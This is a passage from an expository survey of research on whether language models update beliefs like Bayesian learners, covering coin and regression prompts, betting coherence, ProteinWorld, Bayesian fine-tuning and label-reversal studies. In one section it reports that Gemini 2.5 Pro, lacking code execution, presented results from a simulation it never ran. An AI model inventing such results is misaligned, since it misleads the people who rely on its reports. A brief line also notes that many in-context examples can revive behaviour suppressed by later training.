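The regression prompts are a harder test than the coin prompts. Chlon and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B pairs of digits generated by a noisy linear rule and compared its probabilities for the next digit with those of Bayesian regression. The loss above the optimum fell from 0.39 bits after 25 pairs to 0.13 after 100. With two inputs instead of one, it fell from 0.67 to 0.32 bits. The larger Qwen model did no better after 100 examples. The models did learn something about the rule, since after 100 examples with two inputs their predictions were closer to those of the full regression than to those of a regression that ignores either input. But the remaining loss is far larger than the hundredths of a bit lost on coins.

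*Pre-trained Large Language Models Learn Hidden Markov Models In-context* (2025) and *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) both study hidden Markov models. The martingale test doesn't apply to sequences from these models, because the order of their tokens carries information. The choice of reference predictor also matters, because even a Bayes-optimal model has some regret compared with a predictor that knows the true transition and emission probabilities. For a coin, the regret compared with a predictor that knows the coin's bias is about 0.02 bits on the next toss after 32 tosses.

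In *BayesBench*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) tested seven instruction-tuned models from the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, with 3 to 70 billion parameters. They showed each model 100 coin tosses, one per turn of a conversation, and asked it to predict the next one by choosing between two lettered options. They measured the probability the model gave each letter, and swapped the options to cancel any preference for a position. Smaller models often gave probabilities too close to one half. Larger models distinguished the coins better, but their probabilities were often too close to 0 or 1.

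If a coin lands heads with probability 0.75 and a model forecasts 0.95, it loses on average about 0.32 bits more per toss than if it had forecast 0.75. The later training described in the previous section, which rewards correct guesses, could produce this overconfidence. The overconfidence may therefore reflect how the model answers questions more than how it learns from the tosses.

Samanta and colleagues also put the same tosses into a single prompt instead of a conversation. This visibly changed the smaller models' forecasts. It affected the larger models less, but they were still poorly calibrated.

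These tests require the model's token probabilities, which, as Gupta and colleagues point out, are not accessible for closed models such as GPT-4 and Claude. Researchers can estimate the probabilities by sampling many answers, but this is expensive, and the company's software may alter the results. Falck, Gupta, Chlon, Samanta and their colleagues tested only models from 2024 or earlier.

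## Testing the beliefs a language model states

Researchers can also ask a model to write down a probability, even when they cannot access its token probabilities. For example, they can describe a coin with a uniformly distributed bias, list the 32 tosses, and ask how likely the next toss is to be a one. The model may reason in writing before it answers, or write and run a program. If it has learned the add-one rule, it can answer 6/34.

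Calculating a posterior is a different ability from predicting as if one had it. A model could calculate 6/34 correctly and still assign a probability of 0.30 to the next toss being a one when continuing a bare list of the same tosses. Feder and Urbanke's small transformers forecast coin tosses almost perfectly, but they can't apply Bayes' rule to a problem in words. A correct stated answer shows that a model can carry out Bayes' rule, but it isn't evidence that the model's next-token forecasts are a posterior predictive, which is what the log-loss argument is about.

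Papers use the word "belief" in two senses. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026), which builds on the martingale violations that Falck and colleagues reported, uses it for the model's probabilities over possible answers. In *BASIL* (2025), a belief is a probability that the model gives when asked, whether or not anything inside the model corresponds to it.

### Bets that always lose

Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, first tested whether a model's stated probabilities are consistent with each other. A stated probability of 0.6 can be read as a fair price of 0.60 for a ticket that pays 1 if the event happens. A *Dutch book* is a set of bets at these prices that loses money whatever happens. A Dutch book exists exactly when the stated probabilities break the rules of probability.

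Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, gave a 50% probability to a Democrat winning the 2028 US presidential election and 55% to a non-Democrat winning. Tickets on both outcomes would together cost 1.05, and exactly one would pay 1. The model also gave 60% to Russia controlling at least 70% of Donbass at the end of October 2026, but 80% to its controlling at least 75%.

Filbry and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemma 4 31B and the older Qwen2.5-32B on 30 groups of questions: ten about an event and its opposite, ten about nested events like the Donbass ones, and ten about the same event in different words. When they asked each question in a separate conversation, violation rates were above 50% for almost every combination of model and rule. When they asked a whole group in one conversation, Gemini's rate fell to 10%, and Gemma failed on only one of the 30 groups.

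Filbry and colleagues conclude that modern reasoning models are mostly coherent within a conversation. But this version of the test is easy, because a model that can see its earlier answer of 50% only has to subtract it from 100% to get the probability of the opposite outcome. The version with separate conversations is harsh, because it counts any inconsistency, however small. The models' answers varied somewhat at random, so a model whose answers were coherent on average could still fail often. Some of the reworded questions also differ in meaning. Qwen gave a 70% chance that courts would block certain restrictions on postal ballots and a 60% chance that courts would strike them down. Filbry and colleagues count this as a violation, but a court can block a rule temporarily without striking it down.

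*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) points out that a decision maker may sincerely hold beliefs that do not fully follow the rules of probability, so incoherent answers can still be honest.

### Twenty Questions

The next test was a game in which the model tries to identify an animal by asking up to 20 yes-or-no questions. Filbry and colleagues ran it with 40 animals. After each answer, the model updated a list of candidates and rated how well each one fitted all the answers so far. These ratings, rescaled to sum to one, were the model's posterior.

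This posterior has no outside standard, because nobody has specified how likely an otter is to get a "yes" to "Does it live on land?" Filbry and colleagues therefore asked the model itself for the probability of each answer given each animal, and multiplied these probabilities together. The test measures whether the model's ratings agree with its own likelihoods.

The multiplication assumes that the answers are independent once we know the animal. Suppose the model gives the otter a 0.5 chance of a "yes" to that question, and the same chance for "Does it spend most of its time on land?" The product is 0.25, but both answers depend on nearly the same uncertainty, so the chance of two yeses is closer to 0.5. A model that allowed for this dependence would look inconsistent. The model also gave its likelihoods and ratings in response to separate prompts, and in the betting test, stated probabilities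 were least coherent when they came from separate prompts.

### An invented world of proteins

In ProteinWorld, the other environment, the researchers can compute the posterior. Each world has eight fictional protein classes, and each class has its own probability distribution over eight hidden attributes. The prompt contains these distributions, a prior over the classes, and the results of the experiments so far. The model has to state the probability of each class. Filbry and colleagues generated five worlds and used each class once as the true answer, which gave 40 runs of six experiments each.

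Filbry and colleagues tested five models without reasoning: Qwen2.5-32B, Phi-4, two versions of Gemma 4, and Qwen3.6-35B. None updated accurately in either environment. By the end, each gave the true answer a probability at least 30 percentage points lower than an ideal Bayesian agent did. (Filbry and colleagues write "30%", but this is a difference between two probabilities.) The ideal agent also chose its own experiments or questions, so the gap partly reflects the models' poor choices of what to test or ask, as well as their bad updates.

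A smaller world with four classes shows the kind of error involved. The prior is uniform, and one experiment reveals that an attribute has the value −1.466. For the class Xylocorein, this attribute is normally distributed with mean −0.784 and variance 0.430, so the density at −1.466 is 0.354. For Nebulase, the mean is 0.943 and the variance 0.808, and the density is 0.0122. The other two classes are practically impossible. The posterior for Xylocorein is therefore

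$$\frac{0.354}{0.354 + 0.0122} \approx 0.967.$$

Without reasoning, Gemma 4 31B gave Xylocorein a probability of 0.643 and Nebulase 0.357. It chose the right class but treated evidence of 29 to 1 as if it were 1.8 to 1. With reasoning, it wrote out the normal density for each class, normalised the results, and stated probabilities of 0.967 and 0.033.

The three newer models have a reasoning mode, and all improved greatly when they used it. Their posteriors on ProteinWorld were close to exact after any number of experiments. Gemma 4 31B identified proteins as well as the ideal agent, and its updates in Twenty Questions were mostly consistent for up to ten questions. The remaining ProteinWorld errors that Filbry and colleagues inspected were arithmetic mistakes or answers cut off when the model ran out of reasoning budget. Each model had the same weights with and without reasoning, so the improvement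 came from the written calculation. The models' answers without reasoning were still far from the posterior.

### When there is no formula to apply

In a harder version of ProteinWorld, the attributes depend on each other in nonlinear ways and the experiments are noisy. The posterior has no exact formula, so the reference posterior comes from simulation. The table shows Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers after two experiments in a world with four classes.

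| Protein class | Reference | Reasoning and code | Reasoning only | Reasoning, told not to simulate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronocortin | 0.360 | 0.372 | 0.102 | 0.546 |
| Somatoplexin | 0.261 | 0.266 | 0.847 | 0.000 |
| Glycorectin | 0.216 | 0.214 | 0.008 | 0.454 |
| Luminase | 0.162 | 0.148 | 0.043 | 0.000 |

Using reasoning alone, Gemini set up the problem correctly and named simulation as the right method, but then reported results from a simulation it could not run. When Filbry and colleagues told it not to simulate, it reasoned from the average attributes of each class and ruled out two classes with a combined probability of 0.42. Ruling them out set their probability to zero, which no later evidence can raise under Bayes' rule. Gemma 4 31B instead recognised that it couldn't run code and went straight to a numerical approximation, without inventing results.

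With access to Python, Gemini wrote a program that drew a million samples for each class, and its answers were within 0.014 of the reference. Filbry and colleagues attribute the remaining differences to sampling noise in the two simulations. With a million samples, the noise in Gemini's program should be below 0.001, so if they are right, nearly all of the noise came from the reference simulation. A small error in Gemini's program could also explain the differences.

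Filbry and colleagues argue that models with such tools can already make complex belief updates in scientific work. They also question the need for systems such as BED-LLM. In Twenty Questions, BED-LLM uses a model only to estimate how likely each answer is for each animal, and does the rest of the inference outside the model. Three reasoning models identified animals about as often when they carried out the whole procedure themselves.

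In ProteinWorld, though, the prompt supplies the prior and every probability distribution. A scientist usually has to supply most of these from their own knowledge. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) tested reasoning models on optimisation problems closer to a scientist's situation. The models predictably overreacted to new data, whereas a rational agent should not be able to predict the direction of its own next update. Their choices of experiment showed the same overreaction as their stated beliefs, so exaggerated wording was not the cause.

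### Separating a wrong prior from a wrong update

A wrong posterior can come from a wrong prior or from a wrong use of the evidence. Bayes' rule separates these when we write it in terms of odds:

$$\frac{\text{posterior odds}}{\text{prior odds}} = \text{likelihood ratio}.$$

Suppose a coin's probability of landing on 1 is either 0.3 or 0.7, and the prompt gives each possibility a probability of one half. Three flips all land on 1. Each flip favours 0.7 by 7 to 3, so the likelihood ratio is $(7/3)^3$, or about 12.7, and the correct posterior for 0.7 is 0.93. The model's stated posterior is 0.76, or odds of about 3.2 to 1.

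To find the cause, the tester asks for the model's probability before any tosses:

- **It answers 0.20.** Its odds rose from 0.25 to 3.2, a factor of 12.7. The update was correct, and the model had ignored the prior in the prompt.
- **It answers 0.50.** Its odds rose by a factor of only 3.2. The prior was correct, and on a log scale the model used about 45% of the evidence.

Three more tosses can help check whether the model has the wrong prior or keeps using 45% of the evidence. It should give 0.98 in the first case and 0.91 in the second.

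In the Xylocorein example, Gemma's answer without reasoning would be a correct update only if its prior favoured Nebulase by about 16 to 1. The prompt gave the two classes equal probability, so Gemma probably updated incorrectly, but the tester would have to ask for its prior to be sure.

*Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) defines a score, the Bayesian Coherence Coefficient, by comparing changes in a model's log odds with the log likelihood ratio. The study found that among base models from five families, larger and more capable ones were more coherent.

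The likelihoods can be wrong too. A model that overestimates how often a disease causes a fever will reach a wrong posterior even if its prior is correct and its arithmetic is perfect. A tester can detect this error only by comparing the model's likelihoods with outside data.

### Consistent with its own assumptions

In *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026) measured how far a model's stated posterior is from the one its own prior and likelihoods imply, a distance they call the *information processing gap*. Filbry and colleagues describe the gap as a Kullback–Leibler divergence over four fixed hypotheses.

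For example, suppose a model assigns prior probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 to four possible diagnoses, and likelihoods of 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.5 to a test result under those diagnoses. Multiplying each prior by its likelihood and rescaling gives an implied posterior of 0.16, 0.24, 0.40 and 0.20. If the model instead answers 0.30, 0.30, 0.25 and 0.15, the divergence of its answer from the implied posterior is about 0.14 bits. The divergence would be zero if the model's answer matched the implied posterior, even if its likelihoods were badly wrong.

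Chen and colleagues tested several ways for a model to incorporate evidence. Some produced nearly Bayesian updates, while others produced updates that seemed to follow a learned heuristic. The heuristic updates often led to better results on the final task than exact Bayesian updates did. Chen and colleagues conclude that the models' probabilistic assumptions about the world are wrong.

A model that habitually underreacts to evidence could be more accurate than one that follows its own assumptions if those assumptions ignore correlations. Suppose fever and chills each favour one diagnosis by 3 to 1. A model that treats them as independent multiplies these to get 9 to 1, but because the two often occur together, the correct figure might be 4 to 1. A model that underreacts could end up closer to 4. Papamarkou and colleagues raise a similar concern about repeated calls to the same tools, and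 suggest weakening the likelihood in such cases.

### Teaching a model to update

Exact Bayesian calculations can also serve as training data. *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature Communications* in 2026) uses a flight-booking task. In each of five rounds, a model recommends one of three flights to a simulated user and then learns which one the user wanted. The flights differ in departure time, duration, number of stops and price. For each feature, the user has a fixed preference at one of five levels, from strongly wanting low values to strongly wanting high ones. Excluding the user with no preferences, there are $5^4 - 1 = 624$ possible users.

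The reference predictor, which Qiu and colleagues call the Bayesian Assistant, starts with all 624 users equally likely. After each round it eliminates those who would have chosen a different flight, so its posterior is uniform over the rest. Its accuracy on new sets of flights was 58% after one round and 81% after five.

Ordinary language models did much worse. Most barely improved after the first round. The best, Llama 3 70B, reached 58% accuracy after five rounds, compared with 47% for human participants and 33% for guessing. Written reasoning, purely numerical descriptions of the flights and 30 rounds instead of five made no meaningful difference. Using base models made no meaningful difference either, so instruction tuning alone does not explain the failure.

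Qiu and colleagues then fine-tuned three models on example conversations, ten for each user. In one version of the conversations, the assistant always recommended the flight the user wanted. In the other, it gave the Bayesian Assistant's recommendation, which was often wrong in early rounds. The table shows accuracy after five rounds.

| Model | Before training | Trained on correct answers | Trained on Bayesian recommendations |
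|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 61% | 76% |
| Llama 3 8B | 38% | 62% | 75% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 37% | 53% | 68% |

Models learn better from the Bayesian Assistant's guesses, which are sometimes wrong, than from correct answers. Qiu and colleagues had hypothesised that the guesses would teach a model to maintain uncertainty. A simpler explanation is that the guesses are less noisy. Suppose the evidence gives three flights probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 of being the correct answer. The first flight is correct in only 60% of such conversations, but the Bayesian Assistant would normally recommend it every time. Both kinds of training should eventually lead a model to favour the first flight, but it needs fewer examples when the recommendation is consistent.

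The two kinds of training also have different optima. Training on correct answers is like the training of the small models in earlier sections. With enough data, log loss would lead the model to output the posterior predictive probabilities, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. A perfect copy of the Bayesian Assistant would instead give the first flight a probability of one. So Bayesian teaching trains a model to make the recommendation that follows from a posterior, and the model's token probabilities need not forecast the user's choice.

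The training also improved performance on variants of the flight task, on hotel recommendations and on shopping for real products online. Qiu and colleagues could not readily specify a full Bayesian model for the shopping task, so the improvement there shows that a model adapts better to a user, but not how close it is to optimal. All these tasks involve inferring someone's preferences from their choices, so they don't show whether the training would help with coin tosses or medical evidence.

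### What the training changed inside the model

In *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) examined Qiu and colleagues' models, mainly the versions of Gemma 2 9B, on the same flight task. They asked whether a model acts like the Bayesian Assistant, represents its beliefs, uses those beliefs, and correctly turns them into a choice.

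The model trained on Bayesian recommendations agreed with the Bayesian Assistant's choice 84% of the time, and the model trained on correct answers did so 69% of the time. Shuffling the first four rounds made no significant difference to either. When the Bayesian-trained model chose wrongly, it gave the Bayesian Assistant's second choice an average probability of 52% and its last choice 17%. For the model trained on correct answers, these averages were 48% and 26%.

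Linear probes recovered beliefs about the user from the middle layers of both models. After four rounds, the Bayesian-trained model's beliefs were closer to the Bayesian Assistant's, with a divergence of 0.25 compared with 0.40 for the other model.

Tsvilodub and colleagues tested whether the models used these beliefs by inserting activations that represented a particular preference, such as a liking for cheap flights, and checking whether the recommendation changed exactly when it should. They averaged accuracy over cases where the recommendation should change and cases where it should stay the same, so a model that ignored the inserted belief would score about 0.5 at most. The Bayesian-trained model scored 0.77 and the other model scored 0.52, while random activations had almost no effect. The researchers had to change activations in eight layers and at more than 30 tokens at once, because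 changing a single position had no effect.

Tsvilodub and colleagues also fed the beliefs decoded by their probes into an exact calculation of the best flight. For the Bayesian-trained model, this raised agreement with the Bayesian Assistant only from 0.84 to 0.86. The title's claim that the model is as Bayesian as its beliefs allow rests on this small difference. For the model trained on correct answers, agreement rose from 0.69 to 0.78, so its activations seem to contain information about the user that its recommendations don't use. But they trained the probes to reproduce the Bayesian Assistant's beliefs, so some of the inference may have happened in the probes rather than in the model.

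Bayes' rule gives the same posterior whether a predictor updates after every round or combines all the evidence at the end. To test which the Bayesian-trained model does, Tsvilodub and colleagues blocked parts of its attention so that it could use only one of these methods. Agreement fell from 0.84 to 0.68 when the model could only combine the evidence at the end, and to 0.56 when it could only update round by round. The model therefore seems to rely more on gathering evidence from the whole conversation than on keeping a running posterior, though neither description fits it fully.

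## Looking for the same behaviour in realistic tasks

Suppose a language model is given four film reviews, each labelled "positive" or "negative", and has to predict the label of a fifth. The labels might match each review's sentiment, reverse it, be random, or depend only on whether the reviewer liked the ending. To compute the Bayes-optimal forecast, a researcher would need to know every rule that could have produced the labels and how common each rule is in the training text, and nobody has that information.

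Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, point out further problems with natural-language datasets. A model may have seen a public dataset during training, and the distribution the examples come from is often unclear. They used artificial grammars instead, and found that how well a model learned a grammar from examples depended on which tokens stood for the grammar's symbols. A Bayesian learner could show the same dependence if its prior treated some tokens as more likely than others to form patterns, so even with artificial grammars it is hard to tell a strange prior from a faulty update.

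### Fitting the learning curve

As a prompt gains examples, the probability that a model gives to the right answer usually rises. In *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024) derived the shape that this curve should have for a Bayesian learner. Suppose there are $M$ possible tasks. Task $m$ has prior probability $\rho_m$ and gives each example probability $P_m$. After $n$ identical examples, the posterior probability of task $m$ is proportional to $\rho_m P_m^n$. The forecast for one more example is the average of the $P_m$ with these weights:

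$$p(\text{next} \mid n) = \frac{\sum_m \rho_m P_m^{\,n+1}}{\sum_m \rho_m P_m^{\,n}}.$$

To fit this to real curves, Arora and colleagues keep two terms, one for the right task ($\rho^+$, $P^+$) and one for the alternatives ($\rho^-$, $P^-$). They also replace $n$ with $Kn$, where $K$ is an efficiency, so an example can count as more or less than one update. Suppose the right task has prior probability 0.1 and gives each example probability 0.9, while the alternatives give it 0.3. With $K = 1$, the forecast is 0.36 with no examples, 0.60 after two and 0.84 after four.

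Real demonstrations vary in how much information they carry, and this changes the average curve. In the example above, each demonstration favours the right task by 3 to 1, so four of them raise its posterior probability from 0.10 to 0.90. If instead each demonstration has an even chance of favouring the right task by 9 to 1 or carrying no information, four of them raise the probability to only 0.78 on average. A fitted curve would make this look like inefficient learning, although every update was correct.

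Arora and colleagues first tried the law on small transformers trained on GINC, the artificial corpus of Xie and colleagues. They measured error as the root-mean-square error divided by the average probability. When they fitted whole curves, the Bayesian law and three alternatives had almost equal errors, between 0.027 and 0.028. When they fitted only the first 5% of each curve and predicted the rest, the Bayesian law did better, with an error of 0.049, compared with 0.062 for a power law and 0.081 for a logistic curve in the logarithm of $n$. A version of the Bayesian law with more free parameters had the highest error, 0.182, so the advantage depended on limiting their number.

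The fitted priors on GINC were noisy but roughly uniform, and the corpus was a uniform mixture. This match is better evidence than the quality of the fit, because the true prior was known independently.

No such check exists for real language models. Across seven instruction-tuned models with 1 to 405 billion parameters, the average error was 0.163 for the Bayesian law, 0.160 for the logistic curve and 0.168 for the power law. Most of the differences were not statistically significant. Arora and colleagues say that their results are compatible with a Bayesian account but do not prove it, because non-Bayesian laws fit equally well.

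A little algebra shows why a good fit says so little. The two-term law is the same as

$$p = P^- + (P^+ - P^-)\,\sigma\!\left(\log\frac{\rho^+}{\rho^-} + Kn\log\frac{P^+}{P^-}\right), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

This is an S-shaped curve in $n$ that rises from near $P^-$ to $P^+$. The prior odds can put its midpoint anywhere and $K$ can give it any steepness, so every logistic curve between two probabilities is "Bayesian" for some choice of the four parameters, just as almost any coin forecast is Bayesian for a prior chosen afterwards. When several tasks are fitted together, the main restriction is that they share one value of $K$.

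Arora and colleagues also used the law to study how later training suppresses unwanted behaviour, and concluded that enough examples in a prompt can bring such behaviour back.

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, ran a harder test by varying more than the number of examples. They also used *activation steering*, which adds a fixed vector to a model's internal activations to push it towards some concept. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct up to 128 examples of how a person with a certain outlook would answer yes-or-no questions, then measured its probability of answering a new question in the same way. In their account, the examples supply evidence and steering changes the prior. These two effects add together in the log odds, so steering should shift the log odds by the same amount however many examples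 the prompt contains. They fitted their formula on some steering strengths and used it to predict the model's probabilities at others. The correlation between predicted and actual probabilities was 0.98.

This result supports the additive form, but it doesn't show that the model draws the right amount of evidence from each example. In the formula, evidence grows as $N^{1-\alpha}$, where $N$ is the number of examples and $\alpha$ is fitted. A Bayesian who saw equally informative, independent examples would have $\alpha = 0$. With $\alpha = 0.5$, sixteen examples count as four. This discount is a mistake if it arises because the model neglects earlier examples, but not if it arises because the examples repeat each other or vary in how informative they are.

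### Changing the labels

Researchers can also make the examples contradict what a model learned in training. They might label enthusiastic reviews "negative" and hostile ones "positive", then see how the model labels a new review.

The first well-known result suggested that models hardly use the labels. *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022) reports that replacing the labels with random ones barely lowered accuracy on a range of classification and multiple-choice tasks. The set of possible labels, the kind of input and the format mattered more. One Bayesian explanation is that the model uses the examples to identify the task and relies on a strong prior for the relation between inputs and labels. But a Bayesian model should also become less confident when it sees random labels, since they are evidence that the labels are unreliable.

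Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, found this loss of confidence by measuring probabilities as well as accuracy. With random labels, Llama-2-70B gave the correct labels lower probability on all nine tasks. The other models' probabilistic predictions generally got worse too, on tasks they could do with correct labels. Kossen, Gal and Rainforth suggest that the earlier study missed the effect partly because it measured only accuracy and always used 16 examples, while the effect grows with more examples.

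They also showed that models can learn a relation that cannot have been in the training text. They took private messages that two of them had exchanged and asked models to identify the author of a new message from labelled examples. Almost all the models did better than guessing.

**Reversed labels.** In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Wei and colleagues (2023) reversed every label in prompts with 16 examples per class but scored the answers against the original labels, so a model that followed the examples would score below 50%. The accuracy of text-davinci-002, one of OpenAI's largest models at the time, fell from 90.3% with normal labels to 22.5% with reversed ones. Small models' accuracy hardly changed. Accuracy fell as low as 31% for Google's PaLM models, but the instruction-tuned versions never scored clearly below chance.

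Wei and colleagues conclude that large models can override what they learned in training, and that instruction tuning makes this harder. Some kinds of instruction tuning may not have this effect, because text-davinci-002, an instruction-tuned model in OpenAI's InstructGPT family, followed the reversed labels well.

Kossen and colleagues disagree with parts of this. In their tests, even fairly small models learned reversed labels to some extent. But the forecasts stopped improving before they became as certain as with normal labels, even when the models were told about the reversal. Kossen and colleagues conclude that examples cannot fully overcome preferences from training.

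The plateau is hard to explain if the model treats the labelling rule as fixed. If each labelled review favours the reversed rule by 9 to 1, the likelihood ratio after 32 reviews is $9^{32}$, or about $3 \times 10^{30}$. That would outweigh any reasonable prior that did not rule out reversal entirely.

The result with reversed labels is easier to explain if the rule can change within a prompt. If ordinary labelling has a 5% chance of returning at each new example, the probability that the next example follows the reversed rule can never exceed 0.95. This explanation also fits Kossen and colleagues' finding that, when they changed the rule halfway through a prompt, the models favoured the later rule even after equal numbers of examples of each. But forecasts with ordinary labels became more certain, so the explanation requires ordinary labelling to be more likely to return than to disappear.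 That is a plausible assumption about text, but nobody specified it before seeing the results.

*Beyond the Black Box* (2024) interprets adaptation to reversed labels as consistent with Bayesian learning, while Kossen and colleagues emphasise the limits of that adaptation. Real results support both readings, because a rise in the probability of the new labels fits almost any theory of learning. The theories differ on how fast the probability should rise and where it should stop.

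More recent results have the same problem. In *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025), which studies small language models, 51.6% of predictions on one set of film reviews and 52.6% on another matched the reversed labels. A model that gave each label a probability near one half for every review could produce these figures, and it might be doing Bayesian inference from too few examples. The figures could also come from a model that confidently gave half the reviews the reversed label and the rest the normal one, which could not be applying a single rule. Telling these cases apart requires the probabilities for each review.

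*Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) tested models with attention, models that keep a running state instead, and hybrids of the two. All of them learned reversed labels on tasks where the answer depends on a passage in the prompt, although models with attention gained most from extra examples. The ability is therefore not specific to transformers, as we would expect if it comes from the training data and loss.

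### When the context is wrong

Documents in a prompt can also conflict with what a model has learned. Suppose a model has learned to give answer A a probability of 0.8, and a document supports the only alternative, B. If such documents are right 90% of the time, Bayes' rule lowers the probability of A to 0.31. If they are right only 60% of the time, it falls only to 0.73. A model that accepts a false document may therefore be updating correctly from a reasonable estimate of how reliable documents are.

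Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi (2026), in *Information Abundance Paradox*, varied how useful documents were during training. They fine-tuned Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on questions about health, economics, law and psychology. Each training question came with eight documents, of which none, four or all eight were about the question's subject. At test time, the models received documents supporting the right answer, documents supporting a wrong answer, or no documents.

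Models trained with more relevant documents did better when the test documents supported the right answer. They did worse when the test documents were misleading or when there were none.

Relying more on documents is sensible after training in which documents help, so the errors on misleading ones don't show a failure of Bayesian updating. But this reliance can't explain the lower accuracy without documents. Uzunoglu and colleagues suggest that training puts less pressure on a model to store information in its weights when the model can find it in its context. In Bayesian terms, the training seems to have weakened the model's prior knowledge as well as strengthened its response to evidence. Accuracy alone can't separate these two effects for a given question. A researcher would need the model's probability without documents and its probability with documents of known reliability.

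### A known prior applied to real data

Researchers choose the prior for a *prior-data fitted network*, so they know what it is, but they can't be sure it suits the real world. *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference* (Müller et al., 2022) describes such networks. A program draws a random rule that relates the columns of a table to an outcome, then generates rows that follow the rule with some noise. A transformer sees some rows with their outcomes and predicts the outcome of another row. Training repeats this with a new rule for each table.

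The researcher can then put a real table in the prompt, such as one listing measurements from 200 patients and whether each had a disease. The network predicts whether a new patient has the disease without any change to its weights. By the log-loss argument, an ideal network would output the posterior predictive distribution under the prior that the program defines.

Aswadi and colleagues point out that these networks belong to the same class as their transformers for coins and regression. They describe TabPFN, which uses this method, as the state of the art for prediction on small tables of real data, though they did not test it. If they are right, approximate Bayesian inference under an artificial prior can be very useful on data that did not come from that prior.

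Predicting the right outcome often doesn't show that a network's probabilities are right. Suppose the likelier of two outcomes occurs 80% of the time, and one network always gives it a probability of 0.6 while another gives it 0.99. Both networks predict the correct outcome 80% of the time, but their average log losses are 0.85 and 1.34 bits, compared with 0.72 bits for a forecast of 0.8.

Poor uncertainty estimates on real tables could come from the network's prior or from its approximation to Bayesian inference. Testing the network on new artificial tables drawn from its prior can help separate the causes. If its probabilities are accurate on these tables but not on real ones, the prior is probably a poor fit for real data, just as a prior that allows only biases of 0.2 and 0.8 is a poor fit for a fair coin. If they are inaccurate on both, the network has not learned to use its prior properly.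 Fortini and colleagues tried to check whether TabPFN's forecasts are consistent with any prior, but their results, described earlier, were inconclusive.

TabPFN shows that an approximately Bayesian network can be good at realistic tasks. It is not direct evidence about language models, because their training text was not generated from a known prior. Sentence order in a document also carries information, unlike row order in a table of patients.

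### A test that could fail

For a convincing test on natural text, researchers would have to specify the Bayesian forecast before looking at the model's predictions. They could estimate the prior from the model's training data where that data is public, as it is for the OLMo and Pythia families.

Suppose a document's writer may be British or American. Some words, such as "fortnight", are more common in British writing. A researcher puts several of them in a prompt, stops where the next word must be "colour" or "color", and measures the model's probability of the British spelling. For simplicity, assume that British writers always use "colour" and American writers never do. The best forecast is the posterior probability that the writer is British.

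The researcher sorts documents of the same type as the prompt by their other spellings. Suppose that nine are American for every British one, and that each chosen word is three times as common in the British documents. (These numbers are invented.) The prior odds are then 9 to 1 against a British writer, and after $n$ such words the odds in favour are

$$\frac{1}{9}\times 3^n.$$

This gives probabilities of 0.10, 0.25, 0.50, 0.75 and 0.90 after zero to four words. There are no parameters left to fit.

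The words may not be independent. A document that contains "fortnight" might be more likely to contain "whilst" for reasons other than nationality, such as a formal style. The researcher should count how often the words occur together in British and American documents, and multiply the ratios only if the counts justify it. For common combinations, the researcher can also check the reference by counting how often "colour" follows in held-out documents. If the language model predicts these documents better than the reference does, the reference has left out useful information.

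The estimates will also depend on which documents count as similar to the prompt. If reasonable choices give prior odds between 6 to 1 and 12 to 1 against, the Bayesian forecast after two words could range from 0.43 to 0.60. A model's forecast of 0.55 would then be compatible with the Bayesian account, but 0.20 would not.

**Rival rules.** The next table compares the Bayesian forecasts with those of four other rules. The square-root rule uses Bigelow and colleagues' discount with $\alpha = 0.5$. The forgetting rule halves the weight of all earlier evidence with each new word. The averaging rule treats the prior as five earlier observations with an average of 0.10, and each British word as one more observation with value 1.

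| Rule | 0 words | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Bayes, but ignoring the prior | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Square root | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Forgetting | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| Averaging | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.79 |

Four of the rules agree after one word, so a test with a single example could not distinguish them. After four words, Bayes' rule differs from the others, but the square-root, forgetting and averaging rules still almost agree, and only a long prompt separates those three.

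A rival explanation can also be that the model uses the prompt in a simpler way. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Copying to Composition*, built prompts in which copying and following a rule lead to different answers. One prompt defines the endings "or" (big), "um" (one) and "nak" (many) for made-up words. It also includes the example "big one zud = zud-or-um", and the model has to translate "big many wug". Applying the definitions gives "wug-or-nak", while copying the ending of the closest example gives "wug-or-um".

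Of the 17 models tested, six strongly preferred the copied answer and eight strongly preferred the correct one. Model size did not determine the preference. Pythia-12B copied, while the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B followed the definitions. These models could look equally good at learning from examples in an ordinary test, where copying and following the definitions give the same answer.

**Changing the evidence.** If the model uses the words as evidence of nationality, replacing them should change its forecast by a known amount. If it gives a probability of 0.90 that the writer is British after seeing four British words, replacing one of them with a word that is equally common in both countries should lower the probability to 0.75. Replacing it with a word that favours an American writer by 3 to 1 should lower the probability to 0.50. Rearranging the words should not change the forecast if their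 order carries no information in the corpus.

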